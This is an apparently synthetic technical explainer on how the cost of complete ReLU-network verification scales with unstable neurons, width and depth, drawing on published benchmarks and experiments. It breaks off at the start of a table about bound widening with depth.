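# How the cost of complete neural network verification grows with width, depth and unstable neurons: the measured evidence

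## What does a complete verifier do, and why could its work double with every neuron?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine what a trained neural network can and cannot output. Testing runs the network on a finite list of inputs, whereas a verifier analyzes a whole region of inputs at once, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, to determine whether a stated property holds for all of them. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates it. In the worst case, the time it needs can double with each additional neuron. This worst case is clearly not typical, since complete verifiers have proved or disproved properties of networks with more than 100,000 neurons.

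Most networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each layer takes the vector a of values from the previous layer, computes z = Wa + b with fixed weights W and biases b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of z. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. A ReLU neuron has an active phase, in which its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and an inactive phase, in which its input is negative and its output is zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs.

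A property consists of a region of inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a condition on the outputs, usually some linear inequalities. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses a common standard form, which is to show that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region. The solver typically receives the negation of the desired property and looks for an input that satisfies it, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) defines the task. SAT (satisfiable) therefore means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

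*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers by the set of outputs each one considers. The set of outputs a network can produce on a region generally has a complicated, non-convex shape. An incomplete verifier replaces it with a larger, simpler set. If every output in the larger set meets the condition, the property holds. If some output doesn't, the network may be unable to produce that output, so the verifier has to return "unknown". A complete verifier uses the exact set and fails to answer only when it runs out of time.

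### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose a verifier has shown that the input z of a neuron stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the whole region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ReLU(z) is just z. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function. The neuron is unstable only when l < 0 < u. U is the number of unstable neurons before any splitting.

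The bounds come from bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer. In the first layer, if each input x_i can move by at most ε from a centre c_i, then z = w·x + b ranges over exactly the interval w·c + b ± ε·Σ|w_i|. From the second layer on, the incoming values all depend on the same x, and fast methods ignore some of that dependence. Their bounds are valid but too wide, and wide bounds in one layer widen the bounds in the next.

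So U depends on the network, the region and how tightly the verifier bounds each neuron's input. A neuron whose input ranges over [0.1, 2] counts as unstable if the verifier can only establish [−0.3, 2.5]. Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of the bounds on a classifier of handwritten digits. With bounds computed for the small region around each image, the search explored 1.91 subproblems on average and took 0.08 seconds. They then computed the bounds for the full range of possible images and imposed the small region only afterwards. The network and the question stayed the same, but the average rose to about 650 subproblems and 56 seconds, and 0.47% of the images reached the time limit. Wider bounds can make more neurons count as unstable, but they also loosen the approximation of neurons that were unstable anyway, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of U.

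That approximation is the relaxation. Between l and u the graph of a ReLU is a bent line, which is not a convex set. Tjeng and colleagues describe it exactly with an extra variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

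which is a triangle with the bent line as two of its sides. This triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line. A linear program (the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints, solvable in polynomial time) can handle the triangles of all neurons together. The triangle is the best convex choice for one neuron in isolation. A neuron inside a network is not isolated, because its z is a combination of earlier values, and there the combined relaxation can be too loose to decide the property.

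### Branch and bound

When the relaxation leaves the property undecided, a complete verifier splits the problem. The method is branch and bound, and nearly all of its variants run the same loop:

1. Bound. Use the relaxation to bound the worst output that the network could produce in the current subproblem.
2. Test. If even that bound satisfies the property, the subproblem is finished and becomes a leaf of the search tree. Otherwise run the real network on a promising input, such as the one where the relaxation reached its worst value. If the network breaks the property there, stop and report a counterexample.
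3. Split. Pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the added constraint z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in both. The new constraint often tightens the bounds of other neurons as well, and some of them become stable without any split of their own.
4. Repeat with any subproblem that is still open, until none is left.

Isac and colleagues work through a small example by hand, a chain of two ReLUs. Setting the earlier ReLU to inactive immediately produces a contradiction. Setting it to active does not, so the solver splits on the later ReLU, and both cases end in contradictions. The resulting search tree has three leaves, although two ReLUs have four combinations of phases. A certificate records such a tree, with a proof at every leaf.

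Some verifiers split the inputs instead of the neurons, for example by halving the range of one input. Zhou and colleagues describe both methods. Halving an input's range may make some neurons stable, but it does not directly fix any neuron's phase, and the bound that follows applies only to splits on neurons.

### The worst case

Once the verifier has split on all U unstable neurons, every neuron has a known phase in each subproblem. The network is then a linear function within each subproblem, and the condition on the outputs is also linear, so one linear program decides each subproblem exactly. Each unstable neuron at most doubles the number of subproblems, so the tree has at most 2^U leaves. That means up to 1,024 linear programs for U = 10, about a million for U = 20, and about 2 × 10^90 for U = 300.

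*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states the bound as 2^n for a network with n ReLUs. Since a stable neuron has only one possible phase, n can be replaced with U, the number of unstable neurons. The exponential growth comes from the phases, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this fact to prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, even when the inputs, outputs and linear parts grow without limit.

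Could a cleverer algorithm avoid it on every network? Probably not. Katz and colleagues argue that the decision problem is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or". In the translation an input near 1 stands for true and an input near 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

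1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses, and the property asks whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. (Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, with small tolerances throughout.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and nobody has found an algorithm that is.

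Sälzer and Lange point out two gaps in the original proof. It put no limit on how many digits the counterexample might need, although membership in NP requires one, and its encoding of true and false as real numbers did not quite work. They repair both gaps, and the claim stands. They also show that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so a network does not have to be deep to be hard to verify in the worst case. The problem also remains hard when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value.

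Networks of this kind also appear in the annual verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have at most 100 variables and five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons. The benchmark is meant to catch wrong verdicts, since the correct answers are known in advance, and its random formulas are not necessarily hard to solve.

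NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. It implies that no algorithm runs in polynomial time on all instances, unless P = NP. It does not imply that a typical instance takes anything like 2^U steps, or that networks trained for a purpose resemble encoded formulas. Katz and colleagues said this explicitly and compared verification to SAT solving, which has the same kind of worst case but is often reasonably fast.

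### An example with two neurons

A network with one input shows how far the actual work can fall below the bound. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The left neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1] and the right neuron's over [−1.5, 0.5]. Both neurons are unstable, so U = 2 and the bound allows up to four leaves. The function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its true maximum is 0.5.

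The triangle relaxation only approximates this. It allows the left neuron's output to be as high as (x + 1)/2 and the right neuron's to be as low as max(0, x − 0.5). The relaxed maximum is therefore the largest value of (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is 0.75, reached at x = 0.5.

Take the property "f ≤ 0.8". Since 0.75 is below 0.8, the verifier finishes before it has split anything. Two unstable neurons, one leaf.

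The property "f ≤ 0.6" is also true, but the relaxation cannot decide it because the relaxed maximum, 0.75, exceeds 0.6. Running the network at x = 0.5 gives 0.5, which is not a counterexample. The verifier therefore splits on a neuron, say the left one. When x ≤ 0, the left neuron outputs zero and the right neuron's input is at most −0.5, so the right neuron is stable and inactive, and f is 0 throughout. When x ≥ 0, the left neuron outputs exactly x. The right neuron is still unstable, but the relaxed maximum drops to 0.5, which proves the property in this case. The tree has two leaves instead of four. One of the four combinations was impossible from the start, because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. Splitting on the right neuron first would also have produced two leaves.

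Both runs use the same network, region and U. They differ only in the margin, the distance between the true maximum and the threshold, which is 0.3 for "f ≤ 0.8" and 0.1 for "f ≤ 0.6". The quality of the relaxation also affects the amount of work. Plain interval arithmetic, which bounds the two neurons independently, gives an upper bound of 1, so even "f ≤ 0.8" would need further work. A false property can take even less work to settle, as with "f ≤ 0.4", where the test at x = 0.5 immediately finds a counterexample.

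### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard small test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a turn, or no turn, when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over two gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one score per possible advice. The usual test set has ten properties, for example that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

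Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, their solver. It first tries to repair a violated ReLU constraint and splits on it only after repeated attempts. On two of the networks, they compared it with general-purpose solvers, using eight simple questions and a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three questions in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it answered were the ones it could solve without splitting. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Exponential growth was therefore a practical problem for a solver that treated ReLUs naively, but Reluplex avoided much of it on the same questions.

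The ten standard properties were harder. The table gives averages per network, calculated from the totals that Katz and colleagues report for some of these properties.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Time per network | Splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | holds | 9,622 s | 37,131 |
| 2 | 1 | holds | 463 s | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | violated | 2,355 s | 8,129 |
| 3 | 42 | holds | 670 s | 1,240 |
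| 4 | 42 | holds | 297 s | 570 |
| 6 | 1 | holds | 180,288 s | 548,496 |
| 10 | 1 | holds | 19,944 s | 88,520 |

All of these networks have 300 ReLUs, yet the number of splits varies almost a thousandfold between properties. Even the largest count is far below 2^300. U may well differ between the rows because the regions differ, but Katz and colleagues do not report it.

The 2026 competition allows solvers only 116 seconds per ACAS Xu instance, so that the whole set fits into six hours. Every average in the table exceeds the 116-second limit.

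### Four measures of cost

"Cost" can mean several things, which do not always rise together. Users notice solve time, but it depends on the hardware and on how the solver divides its work. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the full method took 3.52 seconds per image, of which 3.44 went into computing bounds and 0.08 into the search. More than half of the images involved no search.

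The number of subproblems is the measure to compare with 2^U. Papers report it as splits, nodes or leaves, but the choice usually matters little because a binary tree with k splits has k + 1 leaves and 2k + 1 nodes. The count is a poor guide to time, though. Properties 2 and 10 in the table needed almost the same number of splits on the networks where they held, but property 10 took 43 times as long. The time per subproblem varies even within one solver. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing all bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem and a faster update takes 0.3 seconds. A solver can therefore shrink its tree and still get slower if each node takes too long.

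Certificate size is the size of the written proof. It grows with the number of leaves and the length of the proof at each leaf, so it can increase even when the tree does not grow.

The competition rewards the share of instances solved. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a time-out earns nothing. Speed brings no bonus, so a solver that becomes ten times faster may gain no points if it still can't solve the remaining instances. The share also depends on which instances the benchmark's proposers chose. For the benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, they removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify, which makes the remaining set harder than a random sample.

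Time limits affect all four measures. When a solver runs out of time, its solve time on that instance is censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds the limit. For Property 1 above, Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks, but the average of 9,622 seconds covers only 41 because the other four timed out. Leaving out such cases makes hard problems look faster to solve than they are, most of all where solve time rises fastest. Entering the limit as if it were the real time has a similar effect, because the curve flattens at the limit when it should keep rising. The median is safer as long as fewer than half of the times are censored. Tjeng and colleagues report that on their largest network, with 107,496 units, their solver hit its 1,200-second limit for 0.31% of the images. If their average of 15 seconds per image counts each of those images as 1,200 seconds, it is a lower bound.

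## How well does the number of unstable neurons predict solve time?

Tjeng and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. They ran their verifier on five classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each test image, the verifier had up to 1,200 seconds to check whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the predicted digit.

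The networks differ in training as well as size. Adversarial training uses images altered by an attack. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, computed with either a linear or a semidefinite program. The table gives averages per image, except in the last column, which gives the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. This share equals the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the network's error rate.

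| Network | Training | ReLUs | U | Labels eliminated | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | certified (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s | 0.01% |
| Convolutional, small | certified (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s | 0% |
| Convolutional, small | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s | 3.00% |
| Two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s | 0% |
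| One hidden layer | certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s | 16.45% |

One of the two small convolutional networks takes 39 times as long to verify as the other. They have the same architecture, so the total number of ReLUs cannot explain the difference, but the slower one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues concluded that solve time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on the number that the verifier cannot prove stable.

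U predicts solve time much less well for another pair of networks. The network with one hidden layer has 298 unstable neurons and takes 312 seconds. The large convolutional network has slightly more unstable neurons and is almost a hundred times bigger, yet it takes only 46 seconds.

The averages also don't show the effect of time-outs. If each undecided image was counted as 1,200 seconds, these images contributed 197 of the 312 seconds for the one-layer network and 36 of the 136 seconds for the adversarially trained convolutional network. Both averages would then be lower bounds on the true average solve time.

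### Eliminating labels

An MNIST classifier outputs ten scores and predicts the digit with the highest one. A counterexample is an input on which a wrong digit scores higher than the right one. Before searching, the verifier bounds all ten scores over the region. If the upper bound on one digit's score is no higher than the lower bound on another's, the classifier will never predict the first digit, so the verifier drops it.

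Suppose the correct digit is 7 and its score always lies between 4 and 9. Bounds of [−2, 3] on the score for 0 rule out 0, because its score is always lower than 7's. Bounds of [1, 6] on the score for 1 don't rule out 1, because the two ranges overlap. If the bounds rule out all nine wrong digits, the property holds and no search is needed.

Before the search began, the verifier eliminated an average of 6.87 of the nine wrong digits in the large convolutional network. In the one-layer network it eliminated practically none, so the search had to rule out all nine. This probably explains part of the difference in solve time between the two networks with about 300 unstable neurons. But it isn't an independent cause, because the verifier fails to eliminate a digit when the bounds on the scores are loose or the true scores are close together. The number of eliminated digits therefore partly measures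 how close the bounds came to completing the proof without a search.

### Counting nodes instead of seconds

Tjeng and colleagues also counted the nodes in the search tree for each image. This count excludes the time spent computing bounds. A count of zero means the verifier decided the image without splitting.

| Network | U | Mean nodes | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
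| Convolutional, large | 312 | 8.18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20,784 |
| Convolutional, small, certified | 121 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,387 |
| Convolutional, small, adversarial | 546 | 749.55 | 0 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 50,360 |
| Two hidden layers | 55 | 87.17 | 0 | 3 | 2,129 | 103,481 |
| One hidden layer | 298 | 4,641.33 | 39 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,887 |

The exception is much larger when measured in nodes, because the one-layer network needed 567 times as many nodes per image as the large convolutional network but only about seven times as many seconds. The large network needed no search on at least 95% of the images, so most of its 46 seconds probably went into computing bounds for its 48,064 neurons. For the one-layer network, the verifier reached the 1,200-second time limit on 16% of the images, so the top percentiles in that row mostly reflect how many nodes it could process in that time.

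A few images dominate the averages. For the network with two hidden layers, 95% of the images needed at most three nodes, while one needed 103,481. The table has only averages for each network, such as a U of 55 for this one, so it can't show whether U predicts which images are slow. Testing that would require U and the solve time for each image.

Tjeng and colleagues give the same averages for six more combinations of network and radius (the most that any pixel may change). An even larger exception is their largest network, a residual network trained on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. It had 1,906 unstable neurons on average but took only 15 seconds and 41 nodes. One reason may be that this network is a poor classifier. It gets 73% of the test images wrong before any pixel is changed, so each of those images is already a counterexample. If the average includes them,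 many of its instances are trivial.

Eleven combinations are enough for a rough comparison of predictors. A rank correlation of 1 means two quantities put the eleven in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. These coefficients were calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Predictor | Correlation with mean time | Correlation with mean nodes |
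|---|---|---|
| Total ReLUs | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| U | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Unstable share of all ReLUs | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Labels not eliminated | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The number of unstable neurons, U, is the best predictor of solve time in these data, which agrees with the conclusion of Tjeng and colleagues. Part of this advantage may come from network size, because larger networks tend to have more unstable neurons and also take longer to bound. The share of neurons that are unstable predicts the number of nodes better than U does. With eleven points, a coefficient below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and several of the points share an architecture. The data support the conclusion that U predicts time better than the total number of ReLUs does, but there are too few points to rank U against the other two predictors.

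### Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

Networks that differ in U usually differ in many other ways too. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore changed U on purpose. During training they added a penalty for every ReLU,

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. The product u·l is positive if the neuron is stable with both bounds away from zero, and negative if it is unstable. The penalty approaches −1 in the first case and +1 in the second as the product grows, so training pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

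They compared each network with a control that had the same architecture and training except for this penalty. They ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on both, with a limit of 120 seconds. The times below cover only the search, not the computation of bounds. Each cell lists the control first.

| Images, radius | U | Mean solve time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94 → 98.68% |
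| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40 → 98.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75 → 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64 → 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69 → 40.45% |

Every reduction in the number of unstable neurons (U) came with a shorter solve time. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points on MNIST, but by more than ten points on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. A heavier penalty on MNIST at radius 0.1 cut U to 16% of its value without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, while lowering accuracy by one percentage point.

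The thirteenfold speed-up in the first row is an underestimate because the verifier ran out of time on 2.87% of the images for the control network, and Xiao and colleagues counted each of these as 120 seconds. These timeouts account for 3.4 seconds of the control network's 6.43-second average. For the network trained with the penalty, only 0.05% of the images remained undecided.

With 177 fewer unstable neurons, the theoretical bound of 2^U fell by a factor of about 10^53, but the verifier was only thirteen times faster. One would expect this if the verifier had been exploring only a tiny fraction of the possible cases all along.

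U predicts solve time less well when we compare the rows. Among the control networks for MNIST, U falls from 278 to 161 as the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.3, but the solve time almost doubles. Among the networks trained with the penalty, U stays between 101 and 108 while the time rises almost sixfold. A plausible explanation is that a larger region brings the worst-case output closer to the threshold and gives each unstable neuron a wider range, and U doesn't measure either change.

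Besides reducing the number of unstable neurons, the penalty can narrow the bounds of neurons that remain unstable, and it changes weights throughout the network. Xiao and colleagues found that weights affect solve time separately. When they set every weight smaller than 0.001 in size to zero, the number of unstable neurons barely changed, from 505 to 503, but the mean solve time fell from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds. A linear program with fewer nonzero weights is easier to solve, so each subproblem probably took less time.

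Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in the one-layer network that was unusually slow for its U. When they removed the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second, the mean solve time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, although the network still had 500 ReLUs. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Some of the network's slowness therefore came from its many small weights, though removing them may also have changed U.

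Xiao and colleagues report that the number of unstable neurons correlated strongly with solve time in their experiments, but that some images with few unstable neurons also took a long time to verify. They left open which other properties made those images hard.

A solver can also reduce the number of unstable neurons while it searches, without changing the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) tests this with the solver NeuralSAT on 51 difficult MNIST problems. Computing tighter bounds to stabilise neurons took a noticeable share of the running time, but the solver finished more problems and spent less time on those it could already solve. The time for one of these fell from just over 300 seconds to just over 200. Both runs use the same network and property, so retraining can't explain the difference. However, tighter bounds also improve the relaxation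 of every neuron that stays unstable, so the speed-up doesn't come from the lower count alone.

### Making stable neurons unstable

The opposite experiment raises U without changing what the network computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents a tool for this called ReluSplitter, which replaces a stable neuron with three neurons that jointly compute the same output.

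Suppose the input z of an active neuron stays between l and u, both positive. The tool picks a number τ between l and u, and creates two neurons in the same layer:

a = ReLU(z − τ) and b = ReLU(τ − z).

Both are unstable because z can be above or below τ. A third neuron, in an extra layer after them, computes ReLU(a − b + τ). Whether z is above τ (so b is 0) or below it (so a is 0), a − b + τ equals z, so the output is still ReLU(z) for every input. (The tool also multiplies a and b by random factors and cancels these in the third neuron.) For each neuron it does not replace, the tool adds a neuron to the extra layer that passes the value on. In convolutional networks, where many neurons share one filter, the tool replaces the whole filter and picks the τ that destabilises the most neurons.

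In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, so z ranges from 3 to 7. With τ = 4.5, the input of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable. The network already had two unstable neurons, so U rises from 2 to 4 and the worst case from 4 leaves to 16. Except where z equals τ, only eight of the 16 combinations of phases can occur, because exactly one of a and b is active.

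Li and Nguyen applied the tool to the first ReLU layer of networks from four competition benchmarks. They kept only instances that the solvers had finished within 60 seconds (ACAS Xu) or 120 seconds (the other three), and tripled the limit for the altered versions. Because the tool also makes the network larger, they built a control version of each network, replacing the same neurons in the same pattern but with two scaled copies of z instead of a and b. If the original neuron is stable, so are both copies. The table gives solve times as multiples of the time on the original network, with the number of original instances in brackets. α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum are complete verifiers, like NeuralSAT.

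| Benchmark | Solver | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
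| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

In most rows the control is barely slower than the original, while the destabilised version takes several times as long. On the fully connected MNIST networks, all four solvers finished all 41 original instances within two minutes. With six minutes for each destabilised version, NeuralSAT finished all 41, nnenum 40, α,β-CROWN 38 and Marabou 28. On the two image benchmarks with convolutional layers, Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised instances that had timed out, this time with a 20-minute limit. Only seven finished, so the other 48 were at least ten times slower than their originals.

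For α,β-CROWN on MNIST, instances took 12.6 times as long on average, but the median instance took 10% longer. Li and Nguyen attribute this gap to the easy instances, where fixed overhead such as loading the network takes up most of the time. Extra unstable neurons also add little time to an instance that the solver can decide without splitting, provided the relaxation remains tight enough. For slow instances, the time limit hides part of the slowdown. Under a limit of 360 seconds, an instance that originally took 100 seconds can be recorded as taking at most 3.6 times as long.

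This is stronger evidence than a correlation across separately trained networks, where a difference in margin could explain the whole difference in solve time. The original and destabilised networks compute the same function on the same region, so they have the same correct verdict and the same margin. The control shows that the added neurons and the extra layer explain only a small part of the difference in time in most cases.

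The experiment still does not isolate the effect of the count, because the new neurons also loosen the relaxation. In the example above, when z = 4.5, a and b are both 0 and the third neuron outputs 4.5. The triangle relaxation treats a and b separately and allows each to be as high as 0.94, so the relaxed output can lie between 3.56 and 5.44. Before the replacement, the neuron was linear and the relaxation was exact. The error spreads to later layers, where it can widen the bounds of neurons that the tool did not change.

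Zhou and colleagues define a stable neuron as one whose relaxation is exact on its interval, so any experiment that adds unstable neurons also adds some looseness. The amount depends on the neurons' bounds. For one ReLU with bounds [l, u], the largest error of the triangle relaxation is −u·l/(u − l), at z = 0. This is about 0.01 for bounds of [−0.01, 2] and 1 for bounds of [−2, 2]. Both neurons add one to U, but the second relaxation is about a hundred times looser.

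Solve time also depends on a network's shape, independently of stability. Marabou was faster on the MNIST controls than on the original networks. α,β-CROWN's control average on the residual networks is so high because it timed out on some controls, even though it quickly solved both the original and destabilised versions. Network shape could explain differences of a few tens of percent in the table, but it is much less likely to explain the slowdowns by a factor of five or more on MNIST.

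The annual competition has adopted the method as a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues describe the same design, which includes original instances alongside destabilised ones. The destabilised instances again get three times the time limit. The competition awards no points for speed, so a slowdown within the longer limit does not lower a solver's score, and the score alone understates the effect of the added instability.

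### Predicting solve time from several features

A developer can compute U from an instance's bounds, but researchers who have tried to predict difficulty have used other features as well as U, or instead of it. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) predicts the analysis time for a given network from the diameter of the input region, to choose how large a region to verify in one step. Once the region is large enough for the analyser to need refinement, the analysis time grows roughly exponentially with the diameter. A larger region makes more neurons unstable, loosens the relaxation and can shrink the margin, so the diameter reflects several causes of difficulty.

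Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, separate these causes. They built 225 instances in which the property provably holds, added two existing benchmarks of image classifiers, and ran five solvers on them. For each instance they computed five quantities:

- the smallest margin found by sampling inputs from the region
- the relative gap between that margin and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, as a measure of looseness
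- the unstable share of the neurons, also based on interval arithmetic
- the number of distinct slopes that the margin has at the sampled inputs
- the effective dimension of the margin's gradient, (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ², where gᵢ is the slope with respect to input i

The effective dimension is about 1 if a single input determines how the margin changes, and about r if r inputs contribute equally. Troxell and colleagues then tested how well each quantity separates instances that timed out from those the solvers finished. The unstable share had little effect on the time-out rate when the effective dimension was small. A network can have many unstable neurons that hardly matter, because the margin depends on only a few inputs and a solver can settle those quickly.

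The last 16 instances in the benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks are among the most difficult. Their relative gaps are at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest, and Troxell and colleagues consider loose bounds the main obstacle there. They also constructed networks that should be easy to search, because the margin has the same slope at every sampled input and the effective dimension is near 0. The solvers still slowed down or timed out as the gap grew. In the convolutional benchmark Oval21, seven instances were verified by at most two of the five solvers, and all seven have an effective dimension above 1,000.

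The closest thing to a controlled test of the margin's effect uses networks whose neurons raise their input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. Troxell and colleagues placed the region at different distances from a known point where the predicted class changes. At a distance of 0.005, α,β-CROWN verified all five instances in about eight seconds each. At 0.001 it verified four, and at 0.0001 only one, with a limit of 300 seconds. The region also grew by a third between the first setting and the last, so the distance may not be the only cause. The distance is also not the margin itself, because it is measured in the inputs and the margin is a difference in the outputs.

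These results do not establish a fixed ranking of U, margin and tightness as predictors of solve time. Troxell and colleagues present their five quantities as complementary. The relative gap already combines tightness and margin because it divides the looseness of the bounds by the sampled margin, so a smaller margin raises the gap even when the bounds stay the same.

Solve time also depends on the solver. One group of 14 instances has pairs of unstable neurons in which at least one neuron is active on any given input in the region. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately does not capture this dependency. With a ten-minute limit, PyRAT verified all 14, taking 21 seconds on average, while α,β-CROWN verified 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. Every solver received the same networks and regions, so none of these five quantities could have predicted which solvers would time out.

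## What happens to solve time when a network is made wider or deeper?

A developer chooses a network's width (neurons per layer) and depth (number of layers), but cannot directly set the number of unstable neurons, U. Increasing either width or depth can raise U and can also loosen the relaxation.

If 10% of the neurons in every layer are unstable, a network with five layers of 100 neurons has U = 50 unstable neurons. Doubling the width raises U to 100 and squares the worst-case number of leaves, from 2^50 to 2^100. Doubling the depth has the same effect if the unstable share stays at 10%. With simple bound propagation, however, the share tends to rise with depth, because the bounds widen from one layer to the next and more neurons in the later layers count as unstable.

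### How bounds widen with depth

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, stores a centre and a radius for every value. If a neuron receives values with radii r_i through weights w_i, the radius of its input is

Σ|w_i|·r_i.

The sum treats the incoming values as independent. If two values always rise and fall together by the same amount, and their weights are 1 and −1, their changes cancel out, but interval arithmetic still adds their radii.

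A layer turns the vector of radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU can narrow an interval but never widens it. Over several layers of active neurons, the computed radii grow with the product |W_L|···|W₂||W₁|, whereas the true ranges depend on |W_L···W₂W₁|, in which positive and negative terms have already cancelled.

An artificial network with two neurons per layer shows how far the two can drift apart. Every layer computes

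z₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ − 0.2 and z₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂ + 0.4

and then applies the ReLU. Both inputs to the network lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights describe a reflection, so the second layer exactly undoes the first, the fourth undoes the third, and so on. No neuron's input ever leaves the range from 0.36 to 0.64, which means that every neuron is always active. But the absolute weights of each neuron add up to 1.4, so the computed radius grows by 40% per layer until the ReLU starts to cut the intervals off at zero.

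| Layer | True range of z₁ | Computed range of z₁ | Neurons counted as unstable so far |
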